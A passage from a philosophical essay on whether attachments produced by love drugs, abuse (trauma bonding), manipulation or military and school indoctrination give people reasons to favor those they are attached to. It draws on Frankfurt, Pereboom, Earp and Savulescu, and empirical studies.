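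Many people still feel that something would be wrong if God made us love him. Ron suspects that they are thinking of love potions, which bypass a person's rational and emotional faculties, usually in secret. He asks us to imagine instead someone who writes a love letter, knowing the recipient so well that he is certain it will win the recipient's love. The letter works because it honestly shows his good character. Nothing seems wrong with the resulting love, even though the writer could guarantee it. Ron concludes that God could cause people to love him in the same way, and that their love, unlike love from a potion, could reflect their own character and values.

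The comparison shows that knowing one will win someone's love isn't objectionable in itself. But the letter writer appeals to values the recipient already has, whereas God would also have created the recipient and arranged for her to have those values. Luke Teeninga describes a case closer to God's, in which a mother genetically modifies her son as an embryo and controls his surroundings so that he will one day give her a gift. Teeninga thinks the gift is really from the mother to herself. Ron replies that genuine love needn't involve genuine gifts. He also sets aside examples that closely resemble God's situation, because they would only provoke the reactions people already have. This reasonably avoids begging the question, but it leaves the question about built-in attachments unanswered.

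### Ownership and reasons

If love creates reasons, requiring that the love be the lover's own does not fully solve the riverbank problem. If B slips A the pill, A may well be compelled in Mele's sense, and then A does not have the extra 15 units of reason to save B. But if A takes the pill deliberately, A has arranged the bypassing, so the love can count as A's own and give A the 15 units, which means A could still create a reason to let two strangers drown.

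An attitude that isn't a person's own can also give them reasons. If a hypnotist secretly gives you a terror of flying, you have a good reason to take the train, even if you regard the fear as completely alien. Likewise, if Ines disowned her love but knew that Paul's death would still shatter her, she would have some reason to prevent it, though perhaps not enough to put him ahead of the stranger. Haji and Cuypers themselves distinguish what love requires of a person from whether the person deserves credit for doing it. A father whose love for his daughter came entirely from a drug might deserve no credit for sitting up with her when she is ill, but he should still do it.

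Mele mentions a possible theory of ownership on which an attitude is autonomous only if there are good reasons to identify with it that don't depend on the person. He rejects this theory, and Weimer agrees, because autonomy means governing oneself, and people can govern themselves badly. No manipulator gave Manson his values, for example, and Mele and Talbert both treat him as responsible for acting on them. The values were his own, even though they gave him no good reason to kill anyone.

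## If evolution and upbringing already engineer attachment, is doing it on purpose any different?

Hanna didn't choose the causes of her love for Tom. Natural selection gave her a brain that forms bonds, her parents taught her to like gentle men, and she happened to sit next to one at a wedding. If none of this counts against her love, it is hard to see why a drug should count against Ines's. Philosophers who defend love drugs often reason in this way, and one can set out their parity argument as follows:

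1. Causes that the lover did not choose, such as evolution, upbringing and chance, produce ordinary attachments.
2. Ordinary attachments can still justify favoritism.
3. The causes of engineered attachments don't differ from these in any way that matters morally.
4. So engineered attachments can justify favoritism just as well.

Savulescu and Sandberg give the best-known defense of something like premise 3. They see "no morally relevant difference" between marriage therapy, a massage, a glass of wine, a steamy potion and a pill, because all of them make the brain more likely to release substances such as oxytocin and dopamine. They were defending couples' freedom to use drugs, not their right to favor each other, so the full argument goes further than theirs.

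Their reason is also too weak, because everything that changes a person's mind changes the brain. An honest apology and a skillful lie might calm an angry husband through the same chemistry, but it matters a great deal which one he heard. Herissone-Kelly adds that a massage only makes oxytocin more likely to be present, whereas an oxytocin spray delivers it directly. Sandberg makes a better comparison in a comment under Earp, Savulescu and Sandberg's blog post *Should you take ecstasy to improve your marriage?* He sees no ethical difference between taking a pill that affects oxytocin and eating an imaginary plant that does the same. That seems right, but the plant works in the same way as the pill, and a massage may not.

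### Evolved love and modern marriage

Earp and colleagues argue that marriages are fragile largely because our inherited psychology, our current values about marriage, and the world we live in fit together badly. Their argument challenges the view, held by some people, that ordinary love is more trustworthy because it is natural.

Earp and colleagues' main example is fidelity. In one survey, 97 percent of respondents said that married people should not have sex with anyone else. Yet even on the lowest estimates, about a fifth of American husbands and a tenth of wives have affairs. Earp and colleagues think our ancestors evolved to want a committed partner and also, at times, other people. Contraception and easy travel have since made affairs less risky, and longer lives leave more time for them. We could respond by changing our values, our surroundings or ourselves. They doubt that most people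 would stop valuing fidelity or give up long lives and travel, and they expect harsh laws to backfire, which leaves changing ourselves, perhaps with drugs.

Parts of this mismatch argument are speculative. One version blames divorce on the fact that we live longer than our ancestors did. A piece in the magazine The New Atlantis disputes this because Savulescu and Sandberg report that divorce is most common among younger couples. The example of fidelity doesn't depend on that version.

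If the mismatch argument is roughly right, evolved love has no special authority. Natural selection favored bonds that helped children survive, whether or not the couple were happy. If Hanna took a drug because she valued her marriage, she would at least have a good reason for inducing her attachment. Sandberg distinguishes couples who drift apart because they discover they can't stand each other from couples whose "flame is gone" although neither has done anything wrong. He thinks a drug could make the second kind of relationship more authentic. That supports Hanna's case more than Ines's, since Ines had no earlier love to restore. But a good reason to cause an attachment is not a reason to favor the person one becomes attached to.

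### Forty-five minutes with a stranger

People can also create closeness deliberately without drugs. In *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness* (1997), Aron, Melinat and colleagues put 50 pairs of students who didn't know each other through a 45-minute exercise during a psychology class. They randomly assigned some pairs to answer increasingly personal questions, from whom in the world they would want as a dinner guest to when they had last cried in front of someone. The other pairs made small talk about topics such as artificial Christmas trees and digital watches.

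Afterwards the students separated and rated how close they felt to their partners on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.06 after the personal questions and 3.25 after small talk, a large difference by the standards of psychology. In two further studies with 140 pairs, closeness did not detectably depend on whether partners agreed on important issues, expected to like each other, or knew that closeness was the goal. In *Not such fast friends?*, Leckfor, Wood and colleagues (2025) studied 286 pairs of strangers, some talking in person and some by text message, and also found that intimate conversation connected them more than small talk did.

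Aron and colleagues were trying to create a temporary feeling, and they doubt that the exercise produces loyalty or commitment. About seven weeks after one study, 57 percent of the pairs they could follow up had talked again, but without a control group we can't tell how many would have done so anyway. So the students weren't attached in the sense that matters here, and even Frankfurt wouldn't say they had a new reason to rescue each other.

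The experiment still supports part of the parity argument. The researchers planned the closeness and chose the pairs, and it is hard to find anything wrong with the result. Who the partner was also seems to have mattered surprisingly little, on average. But the questions worked by getting two people to tell each other about themselves, which the drug in Ines's tea did not do.

### Which differences survive?

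Parents have more control over whom their child loves than any existing drug could give them. A couple who adopt a newborn and care for her every day can be almost certain that she will become attached to them, and nobody thinks her attachment is worse for being so predictable. A high degree of control therefore doesn't spoil an attachment, which counts against the obvious worry that a pill gives somebody too much control over whom a person loves.

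Herissone-Kelly is more worried about the kind of control, because a fairy-tale potion would create a relationship that did not rest on "genuine reasons". But ordinary attraction often starts without good reasons too. In the experiments Suh, Li and colleagues report in *Darling, get closer to me*, men preferred women who were physically closer to them, or who only looked closer because of a visual trick. A matchmaker who seats two guests side by side relies on this effect, even though being nearby is not a merit. The guests then talk, and if one of them is boring, sitting close won't make up for it. So the kind of control does matter, but that doesn't rule out every drug. A drug that fixed the guests' love regardless of what they learned would be much worse than the seating plan, but one that made them like each other at first and left the rest to conversation would be no worse.

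This suggests that getting to know the beloved is what counts. *Familiarity Does Indeed Promote Attraction in Live Interaction* reports that people became more attracted to each other the more they interacted, partly because they felt they knew each other better and found each other more responsive. Ines skipped this stage. However, parents love newborns they hardly know, and a new father may save his daughter first without getting to know her, because he is already her father and responsible for her. Two adults who start as strangers usually have no such tie, and getting to know each other gives them something to appreciate and the beginnings of a shared history, so for them it still matters whether this stage was skipped.

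Whether another agent intended the result matters less. If parents put two brothers in the same bedroom hoping they will become close, and the plan works, the brothers' bond is no worse for it. Suppose a chemical leaks from a laboratory and gives A a lasting love for B. In another version, a scientist releases the same chemical because she wants A to love B. The scientist wrongs A, perhaps because, as Joseph Raz might put it, she subjects A's will to her own. But it would be strange if A had more reason to save B after the accident than after the plot. The intention affects who is to blame, and if B was behind the plot, it also undermines any claim B has on A.

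People profit from ordinary love all the time. A travel company may advertise vacations for single people and then sell a honeymoon to two customers who met on one. Their love is no worse for having made the company money. A company selling a monthly love drug is more worrying, because it earns most from couples who can't manage without the drug and might well prefer to make them dependent. Its profit is therefore a good reason to look closely at what the drug does. Earp and colleagues share the concern about the power of drug companies and call for careful regulation. But if the drug helped couples talk and they could stop taking it, the company's profit would not give them any less reason to care for each other.

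That leaves the possibility that Ines can't later revise her love. Devoted parents can't stop loving their children at will either, and a drug that wears off would be easier to escape than parenthood. But most adult love responds to what people discover. If Hanna learned that Tom had been stealing from her mother for years, her love would probably weaken. If nothing Paul did could weaken Ines's love, it would have a serious defect. Some parents' love is just as hard to weaken, and they may still have reason to help a son who robs them. But that reason could come from being his parents rather than from their love's resistance to change.

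Premise 3 is therefore too general. It may well hold for a drug that makes Hanna patient enough to talk to Tom again, but it doesn't hold for one that makes Ines love a near-stranger whatever he turns out to be like.

### Professor Plum

One might doubt that any of these differences goes deep enough. Whether a love comes from a drug or from ten years of marriage, causes outside the lover's control ultimately explain it. Pereboom relies on a similar thought when he denies that anyone deserves praise or blame. In his four-case argument, Professor Plum decides to kill White for selfish reasons:

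1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning strongly selfish, and he decides to kill White.
2. Neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life so that he will often reason selfishly, and this eventually leads him to the same decision.
3. Plum's community trains him to reason selfishly, with the same result.
4. Nobody manipulates Plum. The distant past and the laws of nature determine that he will be selfish and kill White.

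Compatibilists think people can be responsible even if determinism is true and earlier causes fix everything we do. Pereboom designs all four cases to meet the conditions compatibilists usually propose. For example, Plum identifies with his desire to kill White and can respond to other reasons. Pereboom thinks Plum clearly isn't responsible in Case 1, and that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to make him responsible. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either. As Haji and Cuypers explain, Pereboom holds that people aren't responsible for a decision if its source is beyond their control. Demetriou, in *The Soft-line Solution*, thinks this diagnosis gives the argument its remarkable power because it could explain all four cases at once.

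Compatibilists have two standard replies. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the manipulation argument*, defends the "hard-line" reply, which resists the judgment that a radically manipulated person isn't free and responsible. If ordinary determinism leaves Plum responsible and the cases are alike, he is responsible in Case 1 too. Like the parity argument, this reply begins with the ordinary case and extends the verdict there to manipulation.

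"Soft-line" replies look for a relevant difference between the cases. Some compatibilists say that a person is responsible only if nobody intentionally manipulated them. Pereboom answers that Plum would be no more responsible if a machine formed by chance did what the neuroscientists do. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer instead allows that Plum can be responsible in Case 2, even though somebody intended the outcome from the start. In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff argues that direct manipulation changes the process that leads to the act, so the act no longer counts as an exercise of the person's own intentional agency.

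Suppose we replace the murder with A's decision to save B. The four cases then roughly match an attachment that someone induces at the last moment, one that is built in, one that comes from upbringing, and one that grows on its own. Buckareff's objection would apply best to scientists who press a button while A stands on the riverbank. But Paul drugged Ines once and then left her to think and act for herself, so she is more like Plum in Case 2, although, unlike him, she had other attitudes beforehand. A soft-line reply that draws the line after Case 1 may therefore put her in the same group as Hanna.

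But Pereboom's conclusion doesn't directly apply to favoritism. He thinks judgments about right, wrong and obligation would hold even if nobody deserved praise or blame. So A might have a good reason to save B and still deserve no credit for doing it.

### Running the argument backwards

If ordinary and engineered attachments are on a par, it doesn't follow that both justify favoritism. Someone who is sure that drugging people can't create reasons could accept premise 3 and argue in the other direction:

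1. Engineered attachments give people no reason to favor anyone.
2. Ordinary attachments don't differ from them in any way that matters morally.
3. So ordinary attachments give people no reason to favor anyone either.

Haji and Cuypers use the same strategy against Pereboom. They take his view to imply that ordinary emotional vulnerability is no different in principle from the engineered kind. They doubt anyone would value engineered vulnerability, so they conclude that his view threatens the value of the ordinary kind too. But someone who did value a stepfather's drug-assisted concern could use the same comparison to defend both kinds.

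We can't decide from parity alone which way to argue. We need independent evidence about one of the two kinds of attachment, and the riverbank case provides some. It is very hard to believe that A could, by swallowing a pill, make it right to let two strangers drown. This supports the backward argument, at least for attachments that come with nothing else. Frankfurt would have to either accept this implausible result or find a difference between the pill and ordinary love that his theory doesn't supply.

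The backward argument applies only to attachment itself, so it doesn't rule out all favoritism toward the people we love. Velleman and Kolodny could accept its conclusion and still say that Hanna should save Tom first, because she and Tom have spent ten years together. But if a woman fell in love at first sight last week, without any drug, and has no promise or shared life to appeal to, the argument implies that her love gives her no more reason to save the man than Ines's love gives Ines to save Paul.

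## Does attachment formed under domination give the victim reasons to favor the dominator?

Ines was under the influence of a drug and had almost no past with Paul. Many people who love an abusive partner have not been drugged and have shared years of their lives with that partner. If a shared life is what justifies favoritism, they seem to have a better case than Ines for putting their partners first.

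In *If I Could Just Stop Loving You*, Earp, Wudarczyk and colleagues (2013) discuss Bonnie, a Canadian newlywed whose story they take from the journalist Susan McClelland. After a trivial incident, Bonnie's husband hit her in the face and broke one of her fingers. A few hours later he wept and apologized, and she loved him so much that she believed it wouldn't happen again. The abuse hardly stopped for the next two months. Bonnie said part of her wanted to leave, but whenever he became sweet and remorseful she fell in love with him all over again.

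### How abuse can strengthen a bond

In 1981 the psychologists Donald Dutton and Susan Painter proposed a theory of "traumatic bonding", now usually called trauma bonding, to explain attachments like Bonnie's. *Contemporary Review of Empirical and Clinical Studies of Trauma Bonding* (Reid, Haskell et al., 2013) summarizes the theory's two conditions for such a bond. One person has far more power, so that the other feels increasingly helpless, and the abuse is intermittent, alternating with kindness or at least calm. Psychologists have long known that unpredictable rewards create persistent habits. People keep playing a slot machine through a long losing streak but give up on a broken vending machine after a coin or two. Bob's apologies also bring relief, and Bonnie may feel grateful for the end of a terror that he caused.

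Dutton and Painter (1993), in *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships*, tested the theory on 75 women who had recently left abusive partners, 50 of whom had suffered physical violence. They used interviews and questionnaires to measure the abuse, how intermittent it was, how power had shifted between the partners, and the women's attachment, self-esteem and trauma symptoms. Six months later, the women's attachment had fallen by only about 27 percent. The total amount of abuse, its intermittency and the differences in power together accounted for 55 percent of the variation in how attached the women felt at that point.

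That is a strong association, but the sample included no women who had left non-abusive partners. People also miss non-abusive partners for longer than six months, so we can't tell whether a 27 percent decline is unusually slow. Memory may also have affected the results, since a woman who still longs for her partner may remember more good days between the bad ones, which would make the abuse look more intermittent than it was.

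*The Invisible Abuser* (Lesiak and Gelsthorpe, 2025) reports interviews with 18 British women who said they had stayed with abusive partners only because they loved them. All supported themselves, many lived apart from their partners, and none was a captive or faced threats for leaving. Most of the men had left them, and the women wanted them back. One said she could name a hundred happy moments from the abusive relationship, but none that stood out in her earlier twelve-year marriage. Three had moved to other cities to keep themselves from going back.

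Lesiak and Gelsthorpe conclude that the bond doesn't require captivity and that abusers deliberately manufacture it. The interviews support the first conclusion better than the second, because the researchers heard only the women's side, and a man who is violent and then sorry could produce the same pattern without planning to. Bonnie's attachment counts as induced if Bob plans his apologies and as grown if he doesn't. This seems unlikely to make much difference to what she has reason to do for him, though it does affect how much we should blame him.

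### A famous syndrome with little evidence

People often call such attachments Stockholm syndrome. The criminologist Nils Bejerot coined the name after a 1973 Stockholm bank robbery in which four people, held hostage for six days, afterwards defended their captors. But as The Star's *QuickCheck* (2026) points out, neither of the main manuals of psychiatric diagnosis includes the syndrome, and a review in a psychiatric journal found that most of the supposed evidence came from media reports of famous cases. The best figure for hostages comes from an FBI database of more than 1,200 incidents. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe report that an estimated 8 percent of the victims showed any sign of the syndrome, and that nobody has updated the figure since the late 1990s.

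Researchers have tried to measure Stockholm syndrome. One group gave 764 female students a 127-item questionnaire and then cut it to 49 items, but Reid and colleagues judged that the scale had not been tested enough. Clinicians still use the term. *A Case of Post-traumatic Stress Disorder (PTSD) Complicated by Stockholm Syndrome* describes a woman who, as her other symptoms improved, began to feel empathy and attachment toward the ex-husband who had stabbed her, but a single case can't show that a distinct syndrome exists.

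This means we can't dismiss what Bonnie says about her love by diagnosing her, though it doesn't mean that victims' attachments are unreal. We also shouldn't assume that everyone who sides with a captor is attached to him, because a hostage may be friendly simply to stay alive.

### The fox, Vasanti and the deferential wife

Philosophers have a different explanation for why people come to accept bad treatment. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, through a process he neither chooses nor notices. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want what one can get. A man in a mediocre marriage resembles the fox if he finds himself running down the women who once rejected him, but not if he sets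 out to appreciate his wife's good points.

Martha Nussbaum applies the idea to injustice in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes Vasanti, a woman in Ahmedabad, India, who for years put up with a husband who beat her. Vasanti thought the beatings were bad but that women had to bear them. Nussbaum concludes that a lack of complaint is poor evidence of just treatment, because people who have never had a better option may not think they are entitled to one. She therefore judges women's situation partly by a list of things everyone should be able to have, including safety from violence.

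This explains Vasanti's resignation better than it explains the love of the women Lesiak and Gelsthorpe interviewed. The fox stops wanting what he can't have, but these women could support themselves without their partners and still wanted them.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader warns against concluding that deprived people lack autonomy. A woman who hands her wages to a violent husband may know that she deserves better. She may do it to give her children a quiet week, and that could be her best available option. Aid workers who assume that she can't think for herself will misunderstand her and may feel entitled to overrule her. Khader prefers to work with the woman to determine whether a preference is at odds with her basic flourishing and whether she would be likely to give it up in better conditions.

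But some people do rank themselves below their partners. In *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), Thomas Hill describes a deferential wife who wears what her husband likes, entertains the guests he wants and moves to whatever city suits his career. She seldom forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is happy and sincere. Hill thinks her fault is a lack of self-respect, because she doesn't understand or properly value her own moral rights. A woman who gives up a job for her husband's sake, knowing she is his equal, needn't be servile.

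Calling what a beaten woman does a "fault" would be harsh, and Hill allows that someone who only pretends to be servile to avoid harm isn't servile. His account places the wife's mistake in how she weighs her interests against her husband's, without calling her love fake. She could love him just as much while thinking that her interests matter as much as his.

Whether the victim's deference is autonomous is a separate dispute. Lopez-Cantero discusses Andrea Westlund's account of people who, when asked why they always defer, simply defer again. Westlund thinks that even deep deference can be autonomous if the person can defend it to others. That seems right about some nuns and soldiers, and perhaps about some wives, but it doesn't show that the deference is a good idea.

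### Does Bonnie have a reason to put Bob first?

Suppose that Bob and a stranger are in the river and Bonnie can reach only one of them, so the stranger will die if she saves Bob. She also faces a more ordinary choice between spending her savings on Bob's debts and spending them on a flat of her own. If she pays his debts, she will lose her means of leaving him.

On Frankfurt's bestowal view, Bonnie's love makes Bob's interests important to her, whatever caused it and however Bob treats her. Frankfurt can say that her love lacks full authority because part of her wants to leave. She resembles his unwilling addict, and one of the women Lesiak and Gelsthorpe interviewed compared herself to someone on heroin. But then Bob could give her better reasons to serve him by dominating her more thoroughly, wearing down her resistance until she loved him wholeheartedly. A theory with that implication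 is wrong in some respect. Frankfurt could reply that submission out of fear isn't love. That is true, but it doesn't answer the case of Hill's wife, who isn't afraid of her husband.

Appraisal views disagree about Bonnie. Velleman holds that every person has a worth that can make love fitting, so her love for Bob could be fitting, even though dropping her emotional defenses against him is dangerous. But Velleman doesn't think that love justifies favoritism. Setiya does, so he would have to let her save Bob before the stranger, unless Bob's conduct defeats the permission. For Jollimore, it matters whether she sees Bob accurately. She was wrong to believe that the violence had ended, but his charm on good days may be real. According to Reid and colleagues, some researchers think that victims mistake the arousal of terror for love. If that happened to Bonnie, her attachment isn't a response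 to anything good in Bob.

Defenders of the relationship view can say that only a valuable relationship gives people reasons, and that this one is bad. That answer works for Bonnie's few months of marriage. It is harder to apply to a couple who have been together for twenty years and have two children, where the husband nursed his wife through cancer before he ever hit her. She may still owe him something for the nursing. But she owes him nothing for the flowers he brings after each beating, since they help to keep her where he can beat her again.

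Wong's version of the view, which depends on whether a couple interpret their past in similar ways, has a problem with victims who blame themselves. One of the women in *The Invisible Abuser* spent hours wondering what she had done to make her partner "switch". If an abuser persuades his partner that the violence is her fault, the two of them agree about their past, and they may agree about their future too. Wong would need to add that neither partner was bullied into agreeing.

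Bonnie's strong feelings do give her a reason of some kind, but it concerns herself. Another of the women said of breaking up, "Being without him was worse than the abuse." Pain like that is a good reason to do something about it. Bonnie could relieve it by going back to Bob, or she could endure it until it stops, as the other woman's did after a few months. So her pain doesn't show that Bob's interests should come first, and since he is likely to hurt her again, it usually gives her more reason to leave than to return.

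At the river, then, Bonnie has the same reason to save Bob that any passer-by would have, and perhaps a further one if losing him would devastate her. Neither reason gives Bob a claim to be saved before the stranger, so if she saved the stranger instead, he could hardly complain that she had failed to honor their bond.

Bonnie might still save Bob, and we needn't blame her if she does. Philosophers distinguish justifying an act, which means showing that it was right or at least permissible, from excusing the person, which means showing that she isn't to blame for a wrong act. Suppose that Bob injures a woman in a bar and Bonnie, out of love, gives him a false alibi. Her lie denies the injured woman justice, and her love doesn't make that right. But months of terror and affection may have left Bonnie so little able to refuse him that it would be unfair to blame her. If she lied because he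 would otherwise have broken another finger, she may even have been justified, though by the threat rather than by her love.

### Taking the attachment away

Bonnie's best option might be to stop loving Bob, and Earp and colleagues discuss "anti-love" drugs that might help. In voles, blocking dopamine can weaken even an existing bond. Bonded males that receive a dopamine blocker stop guarding their mates. Earp and colleagues knew of no study that had measured what such blockers do to romantic attachment in adult humans. Some common antidepressants can dull romantic feelings, but they can dull other emotions too. In one study, 80 percent of the patients taking them reported less ability to cry, worry, become angry or care about others' feelings, and a woman trying to leave a violent man may need her anger.

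Earp and colleagues think Bonnie would have the strongest case for taking a more precise drug, if one existed, because her love is plainly harmful and she could consent. They doubt that the drug must be her only way out before she may take it, since some people could manage without it only by suffering terribly. As in Stella's case, they think the drug would make her more autonomous by bringing her feelings into line with her higher-order desires.

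Lopez-Cantero challenges that explanation with the case of Claire, whose partner, Carl, is as abusive as Bonnie's. Claire also wants to want to leave, but Carl persuades her to take a love drug, which replaces her wish to leave with a wish to stay. Her desires now agree with each other as well as Bonnie's do, yet nobody would say that the drug has freed her. So Bonnie's treatment can't be liberating because it brings her desires into harmony. It matters that Carl influenced Claire's choice and that her new wish keeps her in danger.

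Bonnie's choice to take the drug also needs checking, because her sister or her doctor might have pressured her into it. A counselor could ask her whether she wants it while she is living somewhere safe, and ask again some weeks later. The drug's effect matters just as much. If it only weakened her craving for Bob, she would be better able to judge him for herself. If it made her despise him whatever he did, somebody would again have fixed her feelings in advance, even if their motives were kinder than Bob's.

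Some victims don't want to leave. Earp and colleagues say that forcing the drug on such a woman could be justified only with very strong evidence that she can't make her own decisions and faces serious harm, and they worry about people who are too sure they know what is good for her. Lopez-Cantero reports that Earp and Savulescu would rather treat the abuser. Forced treatment might save a woman's life, but it would also manipulate her a second time, because someone would again be changing whom she loves without her consent. Her gratitude afterwards wouldn't prove that the treatment was justified, since she would be judging it with the feelings it had left her.

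People who want to dominate others would also want the power to end love. Earp and colleagues cite an Israeli newspaper report that ultra-Orthodox students received psychiatric drugs to suppress their sexual feelings, at the request of rabbis and marriage counselors. They also note that Americans in the 1950s would have considered interracial love a dangerous attachment. A husband like Bob could use such a drug to end his wife's love for the sister who keeps telling her to leave him.

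## When does teaching loyalty become indoctrination?

Bob made Bonnie more attached to him by hurting her and then being kind. Armies, schools and churches also set out to make people loyal, usually with better intentions, and they often start with children too young to have a view on it. Critics call some of this indoctrination. Lang (2007), in *The Great Indoctrination Re-construction Project*, reports that "indoctrination" and "education" were synonyms until the early twentieth century. The word became pejorative when the philosopher John Dewey and his followers attacked authoritarian schooling, and philosophers have since tried to say exactly what is wrong with indoctrination.

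### Content, method, intention and outcome

Indoctrination does not seem to be limited to religious and political doctrines, although one proposal defines it that way. Beddor (2023) imagines a re-education center that forces inmates to recite passages from Darwin's *The Origin of Species* every day and plays the passages over loudspeakers at night. The inmates are surely being indoctrinated, even though the subject is biology.

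The fault in indoctrination may not lie in the teaching method alone. As the philosopher R. M. Hare pointed out, children learn their multiplication tables largely by repeating them without being given reasons, and nobody thinks that chanting "seven eights are fifty-six" indoctrinates them.

According to I. A. Snook, people indoctrinate if they teach something with the intention that pupils believe it "regardless of the evidence". Casement (1983), in *Another Look At Indoctrination*, argues that no such intention is necessary. A teacher who was drilled in a creed as a girl may drill her class in the same way because she sincerely thinks the evidence is overwhelming and wants her pupils to appreciate it. They could still end up as unable to question the creed as if she had intended this.

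That suggests judging indoctrination by its outcome. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena (2009) say that indoctrination produces closed-mindedness. *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes closed-mindedness as being so emotionally invested in a belief that one can't or won't give it up. But a boy might worship a scrupulously fair biology teacher and refuse to listen to criticism of anything she taught him. He would be closed-minded even though she hadn't indoctrinated him.

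Harvey Siegel combines several of these tests. For him, a teacher can indoctrinate by intending pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence, by using methods that tend to make them do so, or by routinely passing on beliefs without caring whether they are justified. In each case, it counts as indoctrination only if the teacher also suppresses the pupils' own rational evaluation. Michael Hand's *Does Indoctrination Still Matter?* defends what he calls the standard view, roughly that indoctrination gives people beliefs they don't hold on the basis of evidence and argument. *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017) extends the analysis from single teachers to whole systems in which people with authority produce or reinforce closed-mindedness. This account fits armies and churches well, because the result need not be any one person's responsibility.

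### From beliefs to attachments

Nearly all these accounts are about beliefs. Lang (2009) quotes Snook as saying that indoctrination concerns "statements which can be true or false". The belief that Denmark has never fought an unjust war is true or false, but loyalty to Denmark is neither. *Habermas and the Problem of Indoctrination* (Huttunen, 2016) uses a broader definition that includes attitudes, as long as the teaching instils them by bypassing the student's free and critical deliberation. But a baby becomes attached to its parents without deliberating, so a lack of deliberation can't be enough to condemn an attachment unless it also condemns ordinary upbringing.

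The outcome test is easier to adapt. We can ask whether serious facts about the object of people's loyalty could change how they feel or what they do for it, instead of whether they could give up a belief. The test shouldn't be too strict, since a friend who left at the first bad rumor was never loyal. A mother may go on loving her son after he robs a shop. Her love is closed in a worrying way only if she can't believe he did it, or if believing it wouldn't affect whether she would lie to the police for him.

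Method still matters, because some methods make it harder to notice when loyalty has gone wrong. Punishing questions, hiding what the group has done and cutting people off from everyone outside it all have this effect. Songs, uniforms and shared meals create loyalty without argument too, but most are harmless. Teaching loyalty can also help instil beliefs. If closed-mindedness comes from emotional investment, as in Callan and Arena's account, then making a child love the party first may be the best way to make her believe whatever it tells her later.

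### Soldiers and their comrades

Armies have studied how to build loyalty more carefully than most institutions. Kenny (2011), in *Organizational Weapons*, identifies three ways they build it: training, ritual and shared risk. He recommends that armies train and deploy whole units together instead of rotating individuals through them, hold frequent collective rituals, and make sure soldiers see the danger as fairly shared. During the Second World War, General Patton took the last point to an extreme. When another general reported that he had lost no officers that day, Patton told him to put some in exposed positions "until a couple get killed", because it would be good for morale.

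In *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht*, the classic study of military loyalty, Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz (1948) used interviews with prisoners to explain why German soldiers fought on when the war was clearly lost. They estimated that only about 10 to 15 percent of enlisted men were committed Nazis. They thought most of the others kept going because of their "primary group", the few dozen men they lived and fought beside, who gave them companionship, respect and a sense of power.

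Later historians have challenged this. According to Kenny, Omer Bartov and Robert Rush both found in the archives that these small groups had largely broken down by the second half of 1944, because casualties were heavy and the army kept hastily forming new divisions. Rush thinks terror kept many men in line. The Wehrmacht executed between 13,000 and 30,000 of its own soldiers for desertion or dishonorable conduct, and the authorities arrested deserters' families. Bartov puts more weight on years of propaganda in schools, the Hitler Youth and the army. Fritz (1996), in *We are Trying... to Change the Face of the World*, also finds real enthusiasm for Nazism in soldiers' letters. Janowitz himself had reported with Murray Gurfein, in *Trends in Wehrmacht Morale*, that more than half the army stayed loyal to Hitler until March 1945.

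Soldiers may fight hard because they are frightened or believe in the cause, so fighting hard doesn't show how attached they are to one another. Attachment also doesn't always help the army. Kenny cites a study of the American Civil War in which Confederate units with more internal solidarity were more likely to desert together.

In *Brothers in arms*, Whitehouse, McQuinn and colleagues (2014) measured the bond more directly by surveying 179 members of four rebel battalions during the 2011 Libyan revolution. Each man looked at pictures of two shapes that overlapped to different degrees and chose the one that best showed his relationship to a group. Those who chose complete overlap counted as "fused" with the group. Among frontline fighters, 99 percent were fused with their families and 97 percent with their own battalions. When forced to choose the group they were *most* fused with, 45 percent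 of the fighters chose their battalion over their family, compared with 28 percent of members who did jobs such as driving ambulances.

Combat may have caused the difference, or the men most inclined to bond with the battalion may have been the most likely to end up at the front, as the University of Oxford's *Study finds brothers in arms ‘bond like family’* (2014) points out. Surveys before and after a shared ordeal can help distinguish these explanations. In *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever*, Bautista, Fregenal and colleagues (2025) asked 22,826 people in Spain between 2017 and 2022 how fused they felt with their country, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average rose from 2.31 in 2019 to 2.72 in 2020, when the pandemic began, and fell to 2.21 by 2022. They found a similar rise and fall in Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion. Different people answered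 each year, and bonds with a country may differ from bonds with a battalion, but the results suggest that hardship can strengthen a bond temporarily.

Suppose that Emil, a German conscript in 1943, finds two equally wounded men after a battle and can carry only one to safety. One is his friend Karl, and the other is a stranger from another regiment. It seems fine for Emil to take Karl. Each has kept watch while the other slept, and each would expect the other to rescue him. The army deliberately arranged for them to become close, but Karl didn't manipulate Emil, and their training doesn't cancel what they have since done for each other. If Emil's affection faded after the war, as the Spanish results suggest it might, he could still owe Karl something. So the reason to favor a comrade seems to come mostly from their shared history, as Kolodny would say, and only indirectly from their training.

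The worth of what they are fighting for matters more. Suppose the other wounded person is a villager whom Karl shot while the two men were burning her house. Emil helped to put her in danger, which gives her a claim on him that his friendship with Karl can't simply override. Comradeship is also no reason to cover up a crime. Callan, in *Patriotism Without Bad Faith* (2011), retells a story by the American poet Anthony Hecht, who fought in the same war. Hecht saw two machine guns in his company kill a handful of German women and the small children they were leading toward the Americans with white flags. His comrades spent the rest of the day making excuses, for example that the women might have been carrying bombs. Hecht no longer felt close to any of them, but even if he had, that would have given him no reason to repeat their excuses.

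### Children and their country

Hecht said the killings also left him without "the least vestige of patriotism". Schools in many countries try to make children patriotic with flags, anthems and stories about national heroes. Curren (2023) takes it as evident that schools should encourage patriotism only if some form of it is a genuine virtue.

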